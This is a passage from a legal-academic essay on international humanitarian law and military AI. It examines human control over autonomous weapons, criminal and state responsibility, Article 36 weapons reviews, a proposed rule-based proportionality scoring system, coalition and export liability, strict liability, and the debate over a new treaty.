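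Boutin's position can survive this objection, partly because she says only that "elements" of the decision might move to earlier stages, and partly because one of those stages, deployment, can be very close to the attack. A commander who releases a weapon over an empty stretch of road for ten minutes can still weigh the likely harm. The colonel in the invented example switches a system on for a whole district until dawn, and cannot know who will be in each building at four in the morning. The state can set acceptable error rates, permitted kinds of target and minimum review times in advance, but someone still has to assess the civilians present at the time. Boutin does not draw this distinction in the 2021 paper, and without it her proposal could seem to permit more than the law does.

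### Control without supervision

Other writers think the emphasis on human control is mistaken. In their view, IHL requires attacks to be lawful, and the degree of human control over them is secondary. Heller (2023) challenges the assumption, which he finds in nearly every critique of autonomous weapons, that they are unacceptable because they are not human. One claim he disputes is that machines can never comply with IHL because they lack human understanding and compassion. If a machine could reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, its lack of compassion would not by itself make an attack unlawful.

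The objection has less force against Boutin than against campaigners for a ban, because she treats control as a way of implementing existing law. It also overlooks that this law covers how people prepare an attack as well as what the attack does. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a blog post published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that the duty to take feasible precautions falls on human attackers. An army that fires without checking can breach this duty even if it happens to hit a tank. The post accepts, however, that the human decision may become broader, more like a policy that software applies to individual targets.

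Wood defends "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or override after launch, arguing that people can control them through limits set beforehand. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, sound and vibration, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a tractor. Knowing this, the people deploying it can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also limit its range and running time and choose which sensor readings it requires before it attacks. In Wood's view, these choices make the weapon an extension of the deployer's will.

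He considers a demand for direct control over every attack a "ban in disguise" that would also rule out anti-missile defences many people find unobjectionable. He also does not accept that a bad outcome proves a loss of control. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air is grossly negligent but still controls the gun.

Wood and Boutin both attach great weight to decisions made before an attack. Where speed and complexity leave an operator unable to intervene, Boutin sees a loss of meaningful control, while Wood would say that a person can still have exercised that control earlier. Wood's account is persuasive for a weapon with a few known limitations, used briefly in a suitable place. He assumes that users act in good faith and know what the system can and cannot do, and he excludes weapons that continue learning during use. These conditions are much harder to meet with software that infers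 from phone records that a block of flats is a command post. His tank example also deals mainly with distinction. The weapon's sensors might identify the tank correctly without detecting the family in the house beside it, so the deployer would still have to judge proportionality.

### Criminal liability of operators, commanders and developers

Reduced agency has its clearest legal effect on individual criminal liability, which Boutin covers in a part of the 2021 paper drafted with Klonowska's help. Operators with very limited control may have neither the intent nor the awareness of consequences that a war crimes conviction generally requires, so Boutin thinks it could be very difficult to convict them. She mentions a wider approach that would also cover people who foresee and accept the risk that civilians will be attacked. The lieutenant might not be liable even under that approach, because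 nothing she saw suggested the risk.

Commanders are easier to hold responsible in principle. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be liable for knowing of subordinates' crimes and failing to prevent or punish them. Some scholars would apply this to commanders who fail to limit the use of an autonomous weapon, and Boutin adds that neglecting to find out how the system performs may lead to responsibility. She does not discuss the difficulty that, if the operator lacked the necessary state of mind, there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to prevent. A prosecutor would do better to rely on another argument she reports, that knowingly activating an unpredictable weapon can itself be reckless, since the wrong would then be the commander's own decision to deploy it.

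Boutin is most cautious about holding developers criminally liable. A programmer who deliberately designs a weapon to violate IHL could certainly be liable. Usually, though, the harm results from a combination of design choices, human errors and battlefield conditions, and prosecuting a programmer far removed from the attack would "likely amount to scapegoating". She prefers civil liability under domestic law. Moving critical decisions to the design stage would therefore give developers more influence over attacks without making them much more likely to be prosecuted.

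### How AI changes legal judgement

Boutin's colleagues have since shifted attention from the moment of approval to the whole practice of targeting. As part of this shift, Klonowska and Woodcock criticize comparisons of human and machine performance. Stories of Purpose, a website about The Hague, quotes their warning that "even a well-performing AI-enabled system" can have unintended consequences in targeting. This makes it harder to establish lawfulness by comparing error rates. A program that outperforms analysts in a test may lead to worse attacks if it discourages them from looking for other evidence. According to the Asser Institute's summary of their chapter, claims of AI superiority also help states justify major investments in the technology.

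In her doctoral thesis, Woodcock asks how machine learning changes the legal assessments themselves. She places human agency in the everyday work of interpreting IHL, so software can limit it by narrowing an officer's choices, even when the officer formally makes the decision. She argues that machine learning changes how officers understand the facts, brings numbers into standards that call for qualitative judgement, and reshapes legal categories through statistical patterns. If software repeatedly classifies people with certain habits as fighters, for example, its users may gradually come to define "fighter" by those habits.

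In the Amsterdam interview, Woodcock connects this to the law on mistakes. Since commanders cannot foresee when an opaque system will err, its errors can count as reasonable. If Pacholska is right that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the principle of distinction, a loss of agency could protect the state as well as the operator, even though attribution is secure.

Woodcock and Marta Bo, another Asser researcher, raised these concerns at the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in 2026. According to the Asser Institute (2026), Bo discussed how automation bias and mistakes of fact make it harder to prove intent and knowledge, using Project Maven as an example. The two researchers want states to work with developers and operators on concrete measures to preserve human judgement, and to clarify what extra precautions IHL requires when armed forces use decision-support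 systems. They also want states to examine uses that come before any decision to use force, such as threat analysis, where a mistaken assessment could affect that decision.

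## Duties in designing, buying, sharing and regulating military AI

States would not need new law to adopt such measures if Boutin is right that they already have legal duties when they design or buy a system. Her approach, which she calls compliance by design, borrows from value-sensitive design, a method in the ethics of technology in which designers identify ethical values at the start of a project and build them into the product. Her 2021 paper applies this method to law, so that legal obligations become design requirements, like range or weight. Unlike a manufacturer, who may choose convenience over privacy, a state cannot decide that telling soldiers from civilians is too expensive.

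### The sources of the duty

Boutin relies on positive obligations, which require a state to take active steps. The broadest comes from Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which obliges states to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them. For a state's own forces, this includes teaching soldiers IHL and taking measures to prevent violations. Boutin extends this reasoning to software, so that a state must make sure its AI can comply with IHL, train algorithms in line with IHL standards, and not adopt a system that cannot comply. This seems reasonable, because an army that must train the analysts who pick targets should also have to test a program that does the same job.

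Human rights treaties also require states to secure rights within their jurisdiction. This duty extends to technology with both civilian and military uses, which a company may develop before any army takes an interest.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I more specifically requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The answer depends on the intended use. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers give the example of the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israeli population centres during the Gulf War. The same missile might pass a review if its designers meant it only for places without civilians.

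It is less clear whether decision-support software needs a review, because it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. Boutin thinks Article 36 arguably covers it as a means or method of warfare. The DILEMA project's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military*, which she wrote with five colleagues in January 2023, recommends that AI used in targeting "should become subject to" these reviews. That wording suggests that states were not yet reviewing such AI, and perhaps that the law did not yet require them to.

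### Breach before anyone is harmed

Suppose the ministry in the hypothetical city strike has just bought the targeting program. Nobody asked how quickly the phone data go out of date, no lawyer reviewed the program, and no soldier has used it yet. The purchase is clearly attributable to the state. If the state is a party to the Protocol and Article 36 covers the program, the ministry's failure to review it already breaches the article.

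This argument is harder to base on Common Article 1. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in its 2007 Bosnia judgment, holding that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If Common Article 1 obliges states to prevent violations of IHL, the ministry could argue that no breach occurs until the first unlawful strike. Boutin does not discuss this rule. Her best answer would be that training and testing are duties about the state's own behaviour, so a state breaches them by not training or testing.

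Outsiders would seldom find out about a breach this early. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, an early version of a chapter in the 2026 DILEMA volume, Kwik (2025) notes that few states are open about how they review weapons.

### A duty to comply or a duty to try

In the body of her article, Boutin writes that states must design AI "in full compliance" with international norms, but in the conclusion she describes only an obligation "to seek to integrate" those norms. She probably means an obligation of conduct, which a state breaches by not making a proper effort, rather than an obligation of result, which it breaches by not achieving the outcome. She writes of "obligations of diligence", and in 2021 she based the duty on "positive obligations of conduct".

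One of Kwik's hypothetical cases shows why the difference matters. An army tests a drone thoroughly, including on the clothes people usually wear in the region. But from one particular angle, a traditional pattern causes the drone's software to mistake civilians for targets, and several die. The state would have breached an obligation of result as soon as it built a drone with this fault, but it would not have breached an obligation of conduct, because it tested the drone with proper care.

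The United States, Israel and India are among the states outside Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind them, but Common Article 1 does because they are parties to the Geneva Conventions. Many lawyers consider the customary duty to review weapons narrower than the treaty duty, although Kwik sees growing agreement that custom requires a state to ensure it can use its weapons lawfully. Davit Khachatryan, who has written on IHL and military AI, adds that states outside the Protocol often conduct similar reviews. These reviews are limited evidence of a legal duty, since states may conduct them as a matter of policy, and a customary rule requires states to believe that the law obliges them to do so.

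### Developing and buying a system

During development, the duty applies to choices that may look purely technical, such as the system's goals and training data. The DILEMA project wants companies to involve soldiers, legal advisers and ethicists in these choices. It also wants armed forces to test systems in simulations and exercises before using them in combat.

A state that buys a system has to verify that its developers took the state's obligations into account. According to Boutin, it must ask the seller for information and test the product itself, and neither secrecy nor "wilful blindness" excuses a failure to do so. Verification is much easier if the state puts its legal requirements in the contract. If it raises them only on delivery, it may have to choose between an expensive redesign and a system of doubtful legality. Armed forces are under pressure to buy faster. The Stockholm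 International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) examines efforts to speed up the procurement of military AI in Ukraine, the United States and Britain, and the legal obligations that apply. Faster purchases could leave less time for the tests Boutin requires.

### Turning the law of targeting into code

Boutin accepts that engineers may not be able to turn distinction and proportionality into code. But if a system cannot comply with a rule, she argues, the state must either halt its development or redesign it so that humans are sufficiently involved. Continuing regardless would be a failure of diligence. A fifteen-second approval, like the lieutenant's, would not be enough human involvement.

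Kwik and colleagues are more optimistic about code. They outline a hypothetical targeting system that first lists the available attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and timing, and predicts the possible results of each attack and their probabilities. It then scores the results for military advantage (MA) and incidental harm to civilians (IH). To produce the scores, people would label possible results with numbers, and a machine-learning model would learn from these labels to score new results. The system combines the scores with the probabilities to give each attack an expected MA and IH, and applies three legal tests:

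- Proportionality: an attack is lawful only if IH ÷ MA ≤ p, where p is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage.
- Minimising harm: among the available attacks, the system selects the one with the lowest IH ÷ MA.
- Choice of target, under Article 57(3) of the Protocol: if two targets offer a similar military advantage, the system selects the one with the lower IH.

The system also removes attacks that would break a weapons treaty or miss the commander's goals, and ranks the rest by military advantage. Neural networks can do the predicting and scoring, but explicit rules apply the legal tests, so a lawyer can see which test an attack failed.

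An example with invented numbers shows how much law the formulas leave out. A large bomb has an expected harm of 6 and an advantage of 40, a ratio of 0.15. A small bomb has an expected harm of 2 and an advantage of 10, a ratio of 0.2. If p is 0.3, both are proportionate, and the system selects the large bomb because its ratio is lower, although it does three times as much harm. Kwik and colleagues justify using a ratio by arguing that commanders may reject a precaution that gives up too much military advantage. But if the small bomb would achieve enough, it is hard to say that choosing the large one minimises harm.

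No treaty gives a value for p, and Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that commanders do not put numbers on advantage or harm. Whoever sets the threshold and labels the examples therefore makes part of the legal judgement in advance. The formulas also depend on accurate facts. In the invented city strike, the system would have given the abandoned command post a high score for military advantage, and the strike could have passed every test.

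Kwik and colleagues do not claim to have built or verified such a system. They expect that software may soon distinguish military from civilian aircraft, but accept that distinguishing fighters from civilians may remain very difficult. The choice of p is also open to dispute. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), a journal article, presents a similar framework. The 2026 volume edited by Boutin and colleagues includes a chapter on the computational representation of IHL rules, subtitled "Issues, Problems, and Controversies".

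### Faults that appear only in use

Even a diligent state will miss some faults. In another of Kwik's hypothetical cases, officers use a chatbot to help analyse targets. It performed well in tests, but when officers under pressure write urgent prompts, it puts speed ahead of accuracy. A month passes before an outside organisation reports that many approved targets were civilians.

Most rules on repeating a weapons review would not help here, because they apply when someone modifies the system or, under some rules, when its environment changes. Neither had changed, and people had only learned something new about the system. Kwik therefore proposes treating every legal approval as provisional. Armed forces would actively collect data on civilian harm, share reports between units and with their superiors, and revise the approval when necessary. They could also require systems to record their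 inputs and outputs, as a flight recorder does. If an injured state could obtain these records, they would help it prove what went wrong.

Kwik presents repeated review as good practice and a proposal for future law. Article 36 refers to the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a weapon, so it is hard to derive from it a duty to keep reviewing the weapon afterwards. Boutin says a diligent state would continue monitoring, but she would need to base this on Common Article 1 or on the duty to take precautions in attack. The duty of precaution is a strong basis once a danger is known. If reports show that the drones keep killing local civilians, a commander has to act even before anyone knows why. Kwik would accept grounding the drones or using them only where there are no local civilians, but not relying on a commander's guess that particular clothing was to blame and that the drones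 were safe wherever nobody wore it.

### Partners, exports and private companies

One basis for derived responsibility is Article 16 of the ILC Articles, which prohibits a state from knowingly assisting another state in committing a wrongful act. In one of Boutin's examples, a state gives a coalition partner an AI-generated list of possible targets, which the partner is supposed to verify, but the partner attacks without adequate human approval. The assisting state can become responsible once it is aware of this, for instance because the partner keeps hitting the wrong targets.

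Article 16 requires actual knowledge, but Boutin thinks Common Article 1 requires only that the state should have known. A state that sends its partner a target list and never asks how it is used might therefore be responsible under Common Article 1 but not under Article 16. The ILC's commentary on Article 16 also requires the state to give the aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. A state that sends a target list presumably wants accurate strikes, so it may not meet this condition. Lawyers disagree about whether knowledge is enough to meet it, and Boutin doesn't discuss the question.

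In her other coalition example, a state repeatedly uses a biased AI system, and its partners know about the problem but let it continue. Doing nothing is not clearly aid or assistance, so the partners' responsibility depends on whether Common Article 1 obliges states to act against violations by others. Boutin writes that it "arguably" does. The International Court of Justice supported a broad reading in its 2004 opinion on the wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, but the United States rejected it in 2016. If the United States is right, the partners may have no duty under Common Article 1 to intervene.

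A state that receives AI recommendations remains responsible for its own attacks. A 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes commanders with ninety seconds to act on AI recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed". It adds that these commanders answer to Australian law, whatever targeting standard a coalition partner uses.

Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty prohibits a state from authorising an arms transfer if it knows that the recipient would use the weapons to commit war crimes. If Article 6 does not prohibit an export, Article 7 requires the state to assess the risk of serious violations of IHL or human rights. The treaty also applies to parts and components, which Boutin thinks arguably include AI for weapons systems. This argument is more convincing for the recognition software inside a drone than for a program on a headquarters computer. The United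 States and Russia are not parties to the treaty.

For private companies, Boutin relies partly on the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that states must not knowingly allow anyone to use their territory to violate the rights of other states. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. The Court inferred from the circumstances that Albania must have known about the mines, although it did not establish who had laid them. A court could similarly infer what a government knew about a company's exports.

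Human rights law requires governments to exercise reasonable diligence in regulating companies within their jurisdiction, and Boutin suggests testing and certification schemes. She includes companies outside the defence industry, citing Clearview AI, whose facial recognition software Ukraine used in the war. But the victims are often abroad, and under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state owes its duties to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Lawyers therefore dispute whether a government must regulate a local company to protect people in a foreign war.

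### Strict liability

None of these duties helps the victims if every state involved took proper care and broke no rule, as in Kwik's drone case. Under strict liability, a state would have to pay for the harm even if it had not been negligent or breached any obligation. In 2021 Boutin considered strict liability well suited to malfunctions and accidents. She thought it would encourage high standards during development and would require a new treaty. The 2022 article leaves states to debate the idea, for instance at meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

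Boutin does not discuss how strict liability would fit with IHL, which permits attacks that cause civilian harm if the harm is not excessive. If strict liability covered all harm done with AI, a family could claim compensation when an AI-guided missile killed a relative in a lawful attack, but not when an ordinary missile did. States could limit liability to malfunctions, but it is hard to say whether Kwik's chatbot malfunctioned, since the chatbot had always been capable of reacting to urgency this way. The 2026 volume by Boutin and colleagues includes a chapter on the subject, "Between Negligence and Malfunction: How to Address Responsibility for AI Failures".

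### Existing law or a new treaty

In other respects, Boutin advised in 2021 that regulation should "first focus on implementing and enforcing" existing law, with guidance on how to interpret it. Her model was the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding but build on binding obligations. She thought such guidance could later lead to new binding rules.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or target people, and require human control over other autonomous weapons. It argues that existing law leaves gaps in accountability and that a clear ban would stigmatise the weapons even among states that did not join. Boutin's argument lends this some support, because she relies on contested interpretations to apply Article 36 to decision-support software, the Arms Trade Treaty to AI components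 and Common Article 1 to the conduct of partners. A treaty could settle such questions for the states that joined it. But a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover the lieutenant's program, because the lieutenant formally approves each strike. Existing IHL does apply to every attack she approves.

The DILEMA Statement gives no sign that Boutin had changed her mind by 2023. It does not mention a treaty, and describes the existing rules on state and individual responsibility as "powerful tools" for governing AI before deployment. The DILEMA project comes closer to Human Rights Watch when it warns that using data-driven algorithms to identify human targets creates serious risks of violating IHL, but it asks for precise criteria defined by humans rather than a ban. Six people signed the statement, so the omission of a treaty may partly be a compromise.

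Governments have found it easier to agree on non-binding texts. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports that more than 60 states, including the United States and China, signed a call for responsible military use of AI in February 2023. According to Opinio Juris' *De-Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 52 states had endorsed the US political declaration, while the UN expert group on autonomous weapons could not agree on definitions of autonomy or AI. The group later produced a draft text. The group's mandate, which ran until a review conference in late 2026, was to formulate by consensus the elements of a possible instrument, which might or might not be binding. Even if it succeeded, states would have to negotiate and ratify a treaty to be bound by it.
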